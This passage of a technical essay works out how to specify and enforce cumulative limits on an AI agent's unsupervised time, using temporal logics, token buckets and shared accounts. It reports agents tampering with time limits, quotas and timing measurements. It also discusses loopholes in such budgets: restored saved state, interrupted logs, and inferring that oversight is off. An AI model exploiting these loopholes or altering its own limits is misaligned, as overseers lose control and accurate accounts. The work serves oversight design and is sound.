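| above 1.4 | 3 milliseconds |
| above 1.7 | 1.6 milliseconds |
| above 2.0 | none |

The paper's formula counts time in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so a minute is 600,000 steps. The voltage may be above 1.7 for 16 of those steps, or 1.6 milliseconds, which matches the paper's table. A later remark in the paper gives the same threshold as 16 milliseconds, which is ten times too lenient, apparently because the number of steps was mistaken for milliseconds. Someone who copied that figure into a specification might not notice the error, because 16 milliseconds also looks plausible.

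The word "window" also needs a precise definition. Chen and colleagues interpret the standard's window as any one-minute period, whenever it starts. If windows instead followed clock minutes, a source could stay above 1.7 for 3.2 consecutive milliseconds spanning the end of one minute and the start of the next.

The thresholds are nested, so a millisecond at 1.8 counts toward all three totals. A source that has spent 1.6 milliseconds above 1.7 has 1.4 milliseconds left in that minute for voltages between 1.4 and 1.7. Under OSHA's noise dose, by contrast, a worker who has used the full allowance at 100 decibels has none left at 90. Graded limits require a tolerable total for each level but no exchange rate between severities.

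The standard limits single stretches separately. The grid's basic voltage may not exceed 138% of normal for more than one cycle, about 17 milliseconds at 60 cycles per second.

Graded limits could settle the earlier question of whether oversight counts as on when it can raise an alert but cannot stop the agent. A specification might allow 20 minutes per session in which nothing can stop the agent. Alerts could also be off for at most six of those minutes, and the agent could not have write access to a live database while they were off.

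When harm is measured in amounts rather than minutes, Mohammadi counts each action toward the limit by the loss that would remain after all possible recovery. The estimate is pessimistic, so the real loss should rarely exceed it. A limit on the number of actions would treat a canceled draft order, a completed purchase and a signed long-term contract alike, although their losses differ greatly. It would be either too loose for the contract or too strict for the draft.

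Mohammadi simulated fifty purchasing agents with a shared limit of 250,000 dollars. On average, a quarter of a purchase's value could not be recovered, but in one case in twenty the loss exceeded 52%. Each purchase was therefore charged against the limit at 52% of its price, or 20,800 dollars for a 40,000-dollar order. Splitting an order into smaller ones does not reduce its total charge. Losses stayed within the limit in all 300 runs and averaged 48% of it, because the loss on most purchases was much less than the charge. The risk of exceeding the tolerated loss began to rise only when the budget was more than one and a half times that loss.

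These results depend on correct charges. Mohammadi found that losses can exceed the budget when actions are mislabeled, or when one event causes many purchases to go wrong at once. The error would not show up in the account, because the balance would still be within the limit.

### From a tolerated risk to a number

Solved for the time, the exposure formula gives the budget D for a tolerated probability p, when harm arrives at a rate λ per unprotected hour:

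$$D = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{\lambda} \approx \frac{p}{\lambda}$$

The approximation is accurate when p is small. If λ is 0.01 and the tolerated chance is 0.1% per session, the budget is 0.1 hours, or the six minutes in the example.

The period that p covers strongly affects the limit. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 sessions a year and tolerates a 1% chance of harm over the year. The budget for the year is then about one hour, or 3.6 seconds per session if divided equally. Oversight software will rarely restart that fast. The operator could instead set a single total for the year, which would allow six-minute lapses in ten sessions. Alternatively, the operator could reduce λ by withdrawing the agent's more dangerous permissions during lapses.

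For an agent that never stops running, it makes more sense to tolerate a certain frequency of harm. At the same λ, tolerating one harm every ten years allows ten unprotected hours a year, or about 1.6 minutes a day. This is the steady rate r of a token bucket. The capacity K has to cover the longest lapse the operator cannot avoid, so the operator sets it from measurements of the oversight software, not from the tolerated risk. If each restart takes five minutes, this rate allows about one restart every three days.

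The formula can also supply the weights for the weighted form. If each minute is weighted by its rate of harm, the budget is p, the tolerated chance of harm. With the rates used earlier, 0.001 per hour for reading documentation and 0.1 per hour for write access to a live database, a tolerated chance of 0.1% allows an hour of unsupervised reading or 36 seconds of unsupervised write access.

An error in λ leads directly to an error in the risk. The table shows the chance of at least one harm if the author believed λ to be 0.01.

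| True rate per unprotected hour | Budget of 6 minutes | Budget of 1 hour | Budget of 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.01, as estimated | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If the true rate is ten times higher, the six-minute budget carries ten times the tolerated risk and should have been 36 seconds. If it is ten times lower, the budget could have been an hour, and the operator has dealt with needless interruptions. Where harm is much worse than an interruption, the author should use a high estimate of λ rather than the most likely one.

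Testing can provide such an estimate. Suppose the agent runs without oversight for H hours in a harmless copy of its working environment and does nothing that would have caused harm in the real one. Any rate above 3/H would have produced that result less than 5% of the time. Using 3/H for λ gives a budget of about pH/3. If the tolerated probability of harm is 0.1%, a six-minute budget requires 300 hours of testing without harm, and a one-hour budget requires 3,000. A single harm during the 300 hours would raise the estimated rate to about 0.016 per hour and cut the budget to less than four minutes. The agent also has to behave in the test as it would in real work, which is doubtful if it can tell the copy from the original.

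## Choosing the clock and keeping the count

After setting a six-minute budget, an author still has to decide which clock to use and whose minutes count toward the total. Either choice can multiply the risk several times, even if the budget stays at six minutes.

### Minutes, steps, tokens or actions

The noise and reactor rules use wall-clock time, the time that an ordinary clock shows. That works because an hour of a given noise does about the same harm from one year to the next. An hour of an AI agent's work does not stay the same, because agents get faster. Suppose one agent takes six actions a minute, a newer version takes sixty, and each unprotected action has a 1 in 36,000 chance of causing harm. (For the slower agent, this comes to the earlier rate of one harm per hundred unprotected hours.)

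| | Slower agent | Faster agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 6 | 60 |
| Actions in ten minutes without oversight | 60 | 600 |
| Chance of at least one harm in that time | 0.17% | 1.7% |
| Time needed for 60 actions | 10 minutes | 1 minute |

A ten-minute limit allows the faster agent ten times as many actions and ten times the risk, while a limit of 60 unprotected actions would keep the risk at 0.17% for both agents.

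An agent can also speed up without any change to its model. Most current agents run on language models, which read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (These are unrelated to the tokens in a token bucket.) *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds to produce on a data-center processor and 20 seconds on a consumer one. Some providers offer the same model at more than one speed. An operator who switches to the faster mode loosens every limit set in minutes, and any estimate of harm per hour from tests at the slower speed becomes too low.

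| Unit | Tracks risk best when | Misleads when |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | the danger continues whatever the agent is doing, as when a database stands open to outsiders | the agent changes speed or sits idle |
| Computing time, in processor-seconds | many programs run in parallel and each can do harm | the harmful work happens on someone else's computers |
| Agent steps | all steps can do about the same damage | one step starts a script that deletes a thousand files |
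| Tokens | the concern is cost, or how much text people have to review | a short command does great damage |
| Actions of a named kind | each such action carries its own risk | some of them do far more damage than others |

Actions are usually the measure closest to the harm, provided they are counted where they take effect. An agent may request a thousand deletions with a single command, but the storage system that carries them out can count each one.

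A limit can also combine two units, as in "at most ten minutes or 60 actions without oversight, whichever comes first." In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose separate limits on tokens, calls to outside services, rounds of work, computing time and money, with the agent required to stop when it reaches any one of them. They cite a case from late 2025 in which two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. A modest limit in almost any unit would have ended the exchange much sooner.

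### Whose minutes go into the total

Suppose an agent divides a large job among five sub-agents. The rule allows each agent six minutes without oversight, and each sub-agent uses all six. All five comply with the rule, but together they have run without oversight for thirty minutes. At one harm per hundred hours without oversight, the chance of harm is 0.5% instead of the intended 0.1%.

To limit the job as a whole, the author has to add up the accumulated durations of all n agents:

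$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \int_b^e P_i(t)\,dt$$

Here P<sub>i</sub> is the state "agent i is running without oversight". The sum is thirty minutes even if all five lapses happened during the same six minutes, because five agents were working unwatched at once. The oversight software was down for only six minutes in that case, but the exposure formula must count all thirty because each agent could have done harm.

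Ye and Tan require that the budgets an agent gives its sub-agents add up to no more than its own. Splitting six minutes evenly among five sub-agents gives each one 72 seconds, which may be too short for even one restart of the oversight software. A shared budget lets one sub-agent use four minutes if the others need little, but then a single counter has to record every sub-agent's usage.

Restarts cause a similar problem. If the total is kept only within a running program, it returns to zero whenever the program restarts, so ten six-minute runs can add up to an hour without the recorded total ever exceeding six minutes.

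Restoring a saved copy of an agent can also restore time it has already used. Suppose an agent has used five of its six minutes when the operator saves its state. The agent uses the sixth minute, and the operator then restores the saved version, whose records show one minute left. If the agent uses that minute too, it has run for seven minutes, although neither version's records show more than six. Ten restorations would bring the total to sixteen. The balance therefore has to be kept outside the saved state. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for software that runs agents, applies this principle to permissions, so restoring an old version of an agent does not bring back a permission that someone has since withdrawn.

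The account should have the same scope as the tolerated risk. If the tolerance is for a whole year, every agent the operator runs that year should count against one shared account. If the tolerance is for a single job, the account should follow the job through every restart, copy and sub-agent.

The author also has to decide whether waiting counts. In the example, the agent that divided up the job may have spent the same six minutes waiting for its sub-agents, also without oversight. Two people reading the same log could therefore count thirty minutes or thirty-six. Leaving out the waiting time is reasonable if the agent could not act during it.

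### Whether agents can keep time themselves

The simplest way to apply a time limit would be to tell the agent the limit and rely on the agent to keep count. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how well agents work to a set time. They gave three agents 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to automated research, and asked them to work on each task "for a full" period. Each task had three periods, the longest typically sixteen times the shortest. The periods ranged from one minute to 60 hours across all tasks. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

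| Model | Within 5% of the set time | More than 5% over | Typical error, as a factor | Increase in running time when the set time grew 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 34% | 1.18 | 12.1-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 48% | 1.77 | 5.0-fold |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 41% | 2.86 | 1.9-fold |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the instruction. On one question with a set time of 75 seconds, it thought for ten minutes before it first checked a clock, and it answered after fifteen minutes.

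Even Astra ran over in a third of its runs, which is too often for a safety limit. Its overruns were mostly small, though, and these agents were told to fill a period. An agent told to stay under a limit might leave itself a margin. Astra's timing also depended on the software around the model. On a subset of 34 tasks, it was on time in 61% of runs in OpenAI's own agent software and 27% in Anthropic's, although the runs in Anthropic's software also reached the model through a different provider.

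Agents that were on time did not always work for the whole period. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then explicitly slept. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko caution that this is not evidence of evading a monitor. But sleep still counts toward a limit set in minutes, even though the agent is doing nothing.

The agents seem to get their sense of time from clocks and logs. The researchers asked them how long 23 finished runs had taken. Sol's estimates were typically off by 7% when it could see the time stamps. Without the time stamps and other clues, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of 5.4, and the other two models' estimates were off by a factor of about 2.6.

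Garikaparthi tested four older models on 68 short tasks without giving them a clock. GPT-5's median estimate before starting a task was about six times the actual duration. The estimates from two small open models did not correlate significantly with the actual times. GPT-5 also predicted which of two tasks would take it longer. It was right on only two of the eleven pairs in which the task with the harder label was quicker.

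Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) got better results on an easier question in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*. They showed six models two written answers and asked which had taken longer to generate. From the text alone, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time, mainly by judging length. Length is a good guide only when generation speed is constant. When they added token counts and time stamps showing that the longer answer finished first, the two smallest models were right less than 17% of the time, while two models built for step-by-step reasoning still scored at least 94%.

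Text length gives no information about idle time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports that 18 models often failed in tests to account for the time that had passed between messages. An agent that resumes work after a two-hour break may therefore treat old information as current, and would be a poor judge of how much of a two-hour budget was left.

Agents have difficulty planning to a deadline even when they know how time passes. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. The agents knew that each message used up time at 150 words per minute. When the researchers stated the deadline only once, 4% of 300 negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 32% of another 300 when they showed the remaining seconds at every turn.

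When the limit was five to nine messages instead of a deadline, at least 98% of negotiations ended in a deal. The timed negotiations averaged about seven messages, so most were long enough to reach an agreement. An agent can count messages by looking back through the conversation, but tracking seconds requires a calculation that these agents evidently did not make or did not act on. An author who wants the agent to plan around a limit should therefore state it in steps or actions where possible, or show the agent how much remains.

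Showing the agent its balance has a drawback when the budget limits time without oversight. The agent can infer from a falling balance that oversight is off, and an agent waiting for a chance to misbehave unobserved could use that information. It couldn't infer this from a balance of money or calls.

### Keeping the clock out of the agent's reach

Agents have changed or tried to change time limits, quotas and timing measurements on several occasions. In 2024, Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, had tried to extend the time limit on its own experiments. According to OpenAI's 2025 safety report on its models o3 and o4-mini, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that o3 had tampered with the scoring of a speed test, including its time measurements, in 5 of 24 runs. The same report describes a test by Apollo Research, another evaluator, in which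 an agent raised a computing quota after being told not to. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a test of programs for graphics processors, reported that agents had bypassed or altered its timing.

In Apollo's test the agent broke an explicit instruction. In other cases an agent may treat a time limit as one more setting to adjust when its program runs too long. The count is wrong either way, so whatever the agent intends, the clock and the counter have to be somewhere it cannot write to.

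Developers of speed tests have adopted this principle. *CANN Bench* (2026), a test of agent-written code for AI chips, requires the evaluator to keep control of the measurement. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), a similar test, runs its timer in a separate process that the code under test cannot reach. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko put their timer outside the container, the closed-off environment where the agent worked. The agent could read a clock inside the container but could not see or change the recorded time.

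A limit on lapses requires protecting the clock, the running total, the stored limit, the list of agents that share the account, and the signal that oversight is on. If the agent can edit the file that supplies this signal, even a secure counter can add up false values. An agent with administrator rights over a machine can change anything on it, so the counter for such an agent has to be on another machine.

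The timer also has to cover all the work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko stopped theirs when the agent's session ended, which suits a test of timekeeping. The timer for a safety limit should keep running until every program the agent started has also ended.

### Time that nobody can account for

Even a protected clock can give wrong durations, because computers occasionally correct their clocks to match an outside source. If a correction sets the clock back by a minute during a two-minute lapse, the log will show only one minute. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko avoided this with a monotonic timer, which only moves forward and is unaffected by such corrections.

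Small errors add up with the number of lapses because each lapse needs two readings, one at the start and one at the end. If each reading can be wrong by five seconds, three lapses can produce an error of 30 seconds, and a measured total of 5 minutes 40 seconds could really be 6 minutes 10 seconds. The author can require the measured total plus the largest possible error to stay within the limit. With three lapses and a six-minute limit, the measured total could then be at most 5 minutes 30 seconds.

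Missing records can hide much more. In the example session, suppose the crash that caused the third lapse also stopped the log, leaving no record of minutes 40 to 44. The recorded lapses add up to three minutes, so the session seems to pass easily. If the specification counts unknown time as a lapse, the total is seven minutes and the session fails, as it should. Logs are especially likely to have gaps when other things are going wrong, so treating a gap as normal operation is a poor guess, and it would also reward an agent for interrupting the log.

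*CANN Bench* takes the strict approach and rejects any run whose timing its evaluator can no longer trust. Zhang applies a similar rule to actions. If the system crashes after sending a request but before receiving the result, it marks the outcome as unknown. It may not assume nothing happened or simply resend the request. If calls or spending are limited, such a request should count in full against the limit until someone establishes that it failed.

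Under the strict rule, a ten-minute network fault that affects only the log would put every session over the limit, even if oversight worked throughout. An author who finds this too disruptive could allow six minutes of known lapses and ten minutes of known and unknown time combined. The example session would then pass, with three and seven minutes respectively, although its true total breaks the six-minute rule. That may be acceptable if gaps are rare and usually harmless, which past logs can help establish.

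The specification should set a deadline for late records, and might treat a period as unknown if its record has not arrived within two minutes. It should also state what happens if the record arrives later and shows that oversight was on. Returning those minutes to the budget is reasonable, since oversight never lapsed, but whether a stopped agent may resume by itself is a separate decision.

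## Writing the limit in a formal language

"No more than six minutes without oversight in half an hour" could apply to any thirty-minute period, or only to those that start on the hour or half hour. A programmer who misreads it will build a monitor for the wrong limit. A formula has only one reading, and the people who check a design and the people who write its monitor can both work from it.

The formula has to be in a logic that can add up separate periods of time. The most widely used temporal logics have no operator for this. Zhou, Hoare and Ravn designed duration calculus around such an operator.

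### Formulas about intervals

A formula in duration calculus is true or false of an interval, which runs from a start b to an end e, whereas most temporal logics evaluate a formula at a moment. Intervals suit a cumulative limit because the total it restricts builds up over time. Guelev, Wang and Zhan (2018) mention in *Compositional Hoare-style Reasoning about Hybrid CSP in the Duration Calculus* that intervals are also useful because they can cover the complete run of a program, including its end.

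Formulas are built on the length of the interval, ℓ = e − b, and the total time the state P holds within it, ∫P. The interval supplies the endpoints, so the formula does not have to mention them. Let Off be the state "oversight is off" in the 60-minute session with lapses at minutes 10–12, 25–26 and 40–44.

| Interval (minutes) | ℓ | ∫Off | ∫Off ≤ 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60 | 60 | 7 | false |
| 0–40 | 40 | 3 | true |
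| 11–41 | 30 | 3 | true |
| 40–44 | 4 | 4 | true |

Authors can compare these quantities using ordinary arithmetic and combine the comparisons with ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not) and ⇒ (implies). An implication is true whenever its condition is false.

The same connectives can combine states under the integral sign, where they have a different effect. In the earlier example, an agent spends seven minutes outside the monitoring system and another twenty under alerts alone. Let Blind mean that nothing is watching the agent, and NoStop that nothing can stop it. Blind then lasts 7 minutes and NoStop lasts 27. With a budget of ten minutes, ∫(Blind ∨ NoStop) ≤ 10 is false, because at least one of the two conditions holds for 27 minutes. But (∫Blind ≤ 10) ∨ (∫NoStop ≤ 10) is true, because Blind stays within the budget. Both formulas look like translations of "at most ten minutes blind or unable to stop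 the agent."

By an axiom in Hansen and Zhou, the total times for two states add up to the time when at least one holds plus the time when both hold. An account shared by two sub-agents should therefore limit ∫Off<sub>1</sub> + ∫Off<sub>2</sub>. If both are unwatched during the same six minutes, this sum is 12 minutes, while ∫(Off<sub>1</sub> ∨ Off<sub>2</sub>) is 6 minutes.

The calculus gets most of its power from the chop operator, written ⌢. The formula φ ⌢ ψ is true of an interval if some moment divides the interval so that φ is true of the left part and ψ of the right. The example session satisfies (∫Off = 3) ⌢ (∫Off = 4), since any moment from minute 26 to minute 40 divides it that way. By another of Hansen and Zhou's axioms, the durations in the two parts add up to the duration in the whole, which is seven minutes here.

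Chop makes three useful abbreviations possible, or easier to use:

| Abbreviation | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ⌈P⌉ | ℓ > 0 ∧ ∫P = ℓ | P holds throughout the interval, which is longer than an instant |
| ◇φ | true ⌢ φ ⌢ true | φ is true of some subinterval |
| □φ | ¬◇¬φ | φ is true of every subinterval |

In the definition of ◇φ, "true" is a formula that every interval satisfies. The two chops therefore remove an arbitrary piece from each end, possibly of length zero, and φ must be true of what remains. The last line means that φ is true of every subinterval.

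### The gas burner formula and two limits for an agent

The burner must not leak gas for more than one twentieth of any interval that lasts at least a minute. The steps below build the formula for this requirement, with time in seconds.

| Formula so far | What the new piece adds |
|---|---|
| ∫Leak | the total leak time in an interval |
| 20∫Leak ≤ ℓ | that total is at most one twentieth of the interval |
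| ℓ ≥ 60 ⇒ 20∫Leak ≤ ℓ | intervals shorter than a minute are exempt |
| □(ℓ ≥ 60 ⇒ 20∫Leak ≤ ℓ) | the rule applies to every subinterval |

The □ makes the formula apply to every interval within the hour, as well as to the hour as a whole. Suppose gas leaks only once in the hour, for 100 seconds. Without the □, the formula is true, because 20 × 100 = 2,000 is less than 3,600. With the □, the formula must also hold for the 100 seconds of the leak, since they last longer than a minute. It is then false, because 2,000 is more than 100.

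The two rules for the agent session, with time in minutes, are shorter:

$$\int \mathit{Off} \le 6 \qquad\qquad \Box(\lceil \mathit{Off}\rceil \Rightarrow \ell \le 5)$$

The formula on the left sets the six-minute limit on total lapse time, and it is false of the example session because ∫Off is 7. It needs no □, since no part of a session contains more lapse time than the whole. The formula on the right is the five-minute rule. ⌈Off⌉ is true only of intervals that lie within a single lapse, and the longest of these is four minutes, so the session passes. Without this □, the formula would apply only to the session as a whole, and any session with some oversight would satisfy it because ⌈Off⌉ would be false.

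Where switching itself is dangerous, an author may want at least ten minutes between lapses:

$$\Box\big((\lceil \mathit{Off}\rceil \frown \lceil \neg\mathit{Off}\rceil \frown \lceil \mathit{Off}\rceil) \Rightarrow \ell \ge 10\big)$$

Hansen and Zhou write a rule of this kind for the burner, with thirty seconds between leaks. Such a rule enforces the minimum gap even though ℓ also includes the two lapses, because the □ covers subintervals that contain only the last moments of one lapse and the first moments of the next. If the gap were nine minutes, some of these subintervals would be barely longer than nine minutes and would break the rule.

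The basic calculus integrates only states with the values 0 and 1, so it has no direct way to add up dollars. Hansen and Zhou point out that none of its formulas can distinguish two traces that differ at only finitely many moments in any interval. A ban on instantaneous acts therefore has to be written in a logic whose formulas refer to moments.

### Logics that time events

The best-known logic of moments is linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not the time between them. Metric temporal logic adds time bounds. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) calls it the de facto timed extension of linear temporal logic. Its main operators refer to times from the present moment onward, and the interval I limits how far ahead.

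| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G<sub>I</sub> φ | φ is true at every moment in I ("always") |
| F<sub>I</sub> φ | φ is true at some moment in I ("eventually") |
| φ U<sub>I</sub> ψ | ψ is true at some moment in I, and φ is true until then ("until") |

*Timed Temporal Logics* (Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues, 2017) gives the example G(problem → F<sub>≤5min</sub> repair), which means that a repair follows every problem within five minutes. The five-minute rule for lapses can be written the same way, as G(off → F<sub>≤5</sub> on). This metric formula gives the same result as the duration calculus version unless the record stops during a lapse. If a session ends two minutes after oversight goes off, the duration calculus formula is true because the lapse lasted only two minutes, but the metric formula is false under the usual reading because oversight never comes back.

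Specification writers also have to decide which moments count. Bouyer and colleagues distinguish observing a system continuously from observing it only when an event occurs, and show that the choice can change whether a formula is true. In their example, the system starts in state a and enters state c after 3.2 time units. The formula F<sub>≤2</sub> F c means that at some moment within the next two units, c is still to come. The formula is true if every moment counts but false if only events count, because no event occurs in those two units. The same question arises when an agent's log contains only time-stamped events.

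Signal temporal logic applies these operators to measured quantities, using inequalities such as "voltage is at least 1.3" as its basic statements. *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (2024) describes it as a logic of trajectories over continuous stretches of time, and Chen and colleagues report that industry has adopted it widely.

None of these operators measures how much of a window a condition fills. If oversight lapses, "eventually oversight is off" is true and "always oversight is on" is false, whether the lapse lasts a second or an hour. Listing cases would not fully express the six-minute total either. For two lapses, the list might allow at most one minute and at most five, at most two and at most four, and so on, but it would leave out lapses of 1.5 and 4.5 minutes, which also add up to six. A finer list would leave out other pairs, and three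 lapses would need another list.

*Computing Accumulated Delays in Real-time Systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and Henzinger, 1993) calls limits on the time between events "simple real-time properties" and limits on accumulated time "duration properties".

### An operator for cumulative time

Cumulative-time signal temporal logic, which Chen and colleagues used for the grid-voltage limits, adds an operator for accumulated time to signal temporal logic. A formula is either an inequality about the signals, such as x > 1, or a larger formula built from smaller ones with "not", "and", "until" or the new operator, C. Time runs in equal steps. The new formula C<sub>I</sub><sup>τ</sup> φ is true at step t if φ is true at τ or more of the steps in I, counted from t:

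$$\sum_{t' \in t+I} [\varphi \text{ is true at } t'] \;\ge\; \tau$$

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. "Eventually" (F) and "always" (G) are the two extremes of this operator. In a window of n steps, F requires φ to hold at one or more steps, and G requires it to hold at all n.

The operator gives a minimum, whereas a limit on lapses is a maximum. Chen and colleagues get around this by negating the condition. Suppose a log has one entry per second, so that half an hour is 1,800 steps and six minutes is 360. Oversight is off for at most 360 steps exactly when it is on for at least 1,440. For a 60-minute session, the limit of six minutes in any half hour is therefore

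$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,1800]}\;\mathbf{C}^{1440}_{[0,1799]}\;\mathit{on}$$

The G moves the start of the window through the session, and the last window runs from step 1,800 to step 3,599. The example session satisfies the formula because no half hour contains more than five minutes of lapses. Negating the whole operator also works, since ¬C<sub>[0,1799]</sub><sup>361</sup> off means that oversight is off for at most 360 steps in the window. This version is safer to write by hand because its threshold doesn't depend on the number of steps in the window.

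That number is easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues' formula for the grid uses the window [0, 600000] for one minute in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and requires the voltage to be below 1.7 for at least 600,000 − 16 steps. But that window contains 600,001 steps, so the voltage may be at or above 1.7 for 17 of them, which is 1.7 milliseconds instead of the 1.6 the standard allows. Ending the window at 599,999 would correct this.

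The operator also looks forward, which matters when it follows "until". Chen and colleagues describe a battery that absorbs surplus solar power, with this requirement in one-second steps:

$$x_1 > 100 \;\;\mathbf{U}_{[0,7200]}\;\; \mathbf{C}^{3000}_{[0,3600]}\; x_2 < 1.1$$

In this formula, x<sub>1</sub> is the charging rate and x<sub>2</sub> is the voltage. Its stated meaning is to charge until the voltage has been stable for at least 50 minutes in an hour. As written, though, charging may stop at the start of that hour, before anyone knows how the voltage will behave. If the same pattern were used to withhold an agent's permissions until oversight had been reliable for an hour, the agent could regain them an hour early. The formula should also require the permissions to stay withdrawn during that hour.

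Because all steps have the same length, an agent's log usually has to be converted into evenly spaced samples first. Sampling once per second works for lapses of minutes, but it misses any lapse that begins and ends between two samples. With a sample every ten seconds, the six-minute limit becomes 36 steps, and the conversion can miss lapses of almost ten seconds.

### Robustness is a margin in the signals

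Signal temporal logic can give a number, called robustness, as well as a verdict. A positive value means the formula is true, and a negative value means it is false. The size of the number shows how far all the signal values could shift without changing the verdict.

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x − c |
| ¬φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
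| F<sub>I</sub> φ | the largest value of φ in the window |
| G<sub>I</sub> φ | the smallest value of φ in the window |
| C<sub>I</sub><sup>τ</sup> φ | the τ-th largest value of φ in the window |

Chen and colleagues contributed the last line. They round τ up if it is not a whole number. The line works because φ is true at τ or more steps when at least τ of its values are positive, which is the case when the τ-th largest value is positive.

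The paper gives the example C<sub>[2,8]</sub><sup>4</sup> (x > 1), which requires x to exceed 1 at four or more of the seven steps from 2 to 8, and applies it to two signals.

| Step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A: x | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Signal A: x − 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Signal B: x | 2 | −3 | −4 | 7 | −5 | −1 | 0 |
| Signal B: x − 1 | 1 | −4 | −5 | 6 | −6 | −2 | −1 |

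Signal A exceeds 1 at six steps, so the formula is true. Its margins, from largest to smallest, are 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1. The fourth is 3, so the robustness is 3. The paper gives 4, which is a mistake, because lowering every value of x by 3.5 would leave only steps 5, 6 and 8 above 1 and make the formula false.

Signal B exceeds 1 only at steps 2 and 5, so the formula is false. The signal's fourth-largest margin is −2, so raising every value by slightly more than 2 would bring steps 7 and 8 above 1 and make the formula true.

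Someone running an agent would probably like to know how much of the budget is left, but robustness does not measure this. A signal that is 100 at exactly four steps and 0 at the other three has a robustness of 99, although losing one good step would make the formula false. A signal that is 1.1 at all seven steps has a robustness of only 0.1, although it could lose three of them and still satisfy the formula.

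For a limit on time without oversight, the robustness value indicates little beyond whether the agent has exceeded the limit. Suppose the log records 1 while oversight is off and 0 while it is on, and "off" means a value of at least 0.5. The robustness of the six-minute limit is then 0.5 whether the agent has used none of its six minutes or all of them, and −0.5 once it has used more. A monitor should instead report the accumulated time, so that after 300 seconds of lapses in the window it shows 60 seconds remaining.

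### Which logics can express a total

Chen and colleagues write that neither signal temporal logic nor any other temporal logic they know of can express cumulative-time requirements. They give no proof, and the claim about other logics is wrong. Duration calculus could already express such requirements in 1991. In 1993, Bouajjani, Echahed and Sifakis, in *On model checking for real-time properties with durations*, extended the real-time logic TCTL so that it could refer to how long a property is true.

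Lakhneche and Hooman (1995), in *Metric temporal logic with durations*, added an integral to metric temporal logic itself. Pedro, Pereira and colleagues, in *Monitoring for a decidable fragment of MTL-R*, set out its definition. The term ∫<sup>η</sup>φ stands for the total time for which φ is true during the next η units. The limit of six minutes in any half hour is then

$$\mathbf{G}\left(\int^{30}\mathit{off} \;\le\; 6\right)$$

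This version does not require equal steps. The φ under the integral can also be a temporal formula, which basic duration calculus does not allow. For example, an author could count only the time when oversight is off and will not return within the next minute. The last minute of every lapse would then not count, so the example session would total four minutes instead of seven. Pedro and colleagues note that this logic is more expressive than duration calculus, though no algorithm can settle every question about its formulas.

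Chen and colleagues acknowledge that signal convolution logic, published in 2018, can express cumulative-time properties, which is a counterexample to their broader claim. They object that people writing specifications in it have to understand convolution. This is a fair complaint about convenience, but it does not support the broader claim.

Their claim about signal temporal logic also fails in the setting they chose, where time runs in steps. They compare a signal that is positive for 10 of 20 time units with one that is positive for 15, and write that no formula holds for one and not the other. But the second signal must be positive at some step where the first is not, so a formula saying that the signal is positive at that step holds only for the second.

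A single formula can even express the total itself. "At least four of the seven steps" means that steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 are all good, or steps 2, 3, 4 and 6, and so on through every set of four:

$$\bigvee_{\substack{S \subseteq \{2,\dots,8\} \\ |S| = 4}} \;\bigwedge_{k \in S} \mathbf{F}_{[k,k]}\,(x > 1)$$

The large ∨ joins the cases with "or", and the large ∧ joins the steps in each case with "and". The window [k, k] contains only step k. There are 35 ways to choose four steps out of seven, so the formula has 35 cases. The same method works for any bounded window, so the cumulative-time operator adds no expressive power there.

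It does save a lot of writing. Without it, the most direct formula for six minutes in half an hour, at one step per second, lists every set of 361 steps out of 1,800, and the number of these sets has almost 400 digits. A shorter method goes through the steps in order. At least k of the remaining steps are good if either the next one is good and at least k − 1 of those after it are, or at least k of those after it are. If a program stores each repeated part once, this takes about 650,000 parts. C<sub>[0,1799]</sub><sup>361</sup> replaces this whole formula, which nobody would want to check by hand.

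### When time is continuous

Listing steps is impossible in continuous time because any interval contains infinitely many moments. The published theorems mostly concern the related problem of counting the moments when something happens. This is relevant to limits such as "at most two calls in any minute".

*Expressiveness of Metric modalities for continuous time* (Hirshfeld and Rabinovich, 2007) considers a logic with "until", its mirror image "since", and operators for "within the next unit of time" and "within the last unit". It proves that this logic cannot express "at least twice within the next unit". The proof uses an event that occurs every two thirds of a unit. From some point on, any formula about this event is always true, always false, true exactly when the event occurs, or true exactly when it does not. "At least twice within the next unit" fits none of these descriptions, because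 it becomes true halfway through each gap between events and false again at the next event. The paper also proves that no finite set of such operators can express "at least n times" for every n over the whole line of real numbers.

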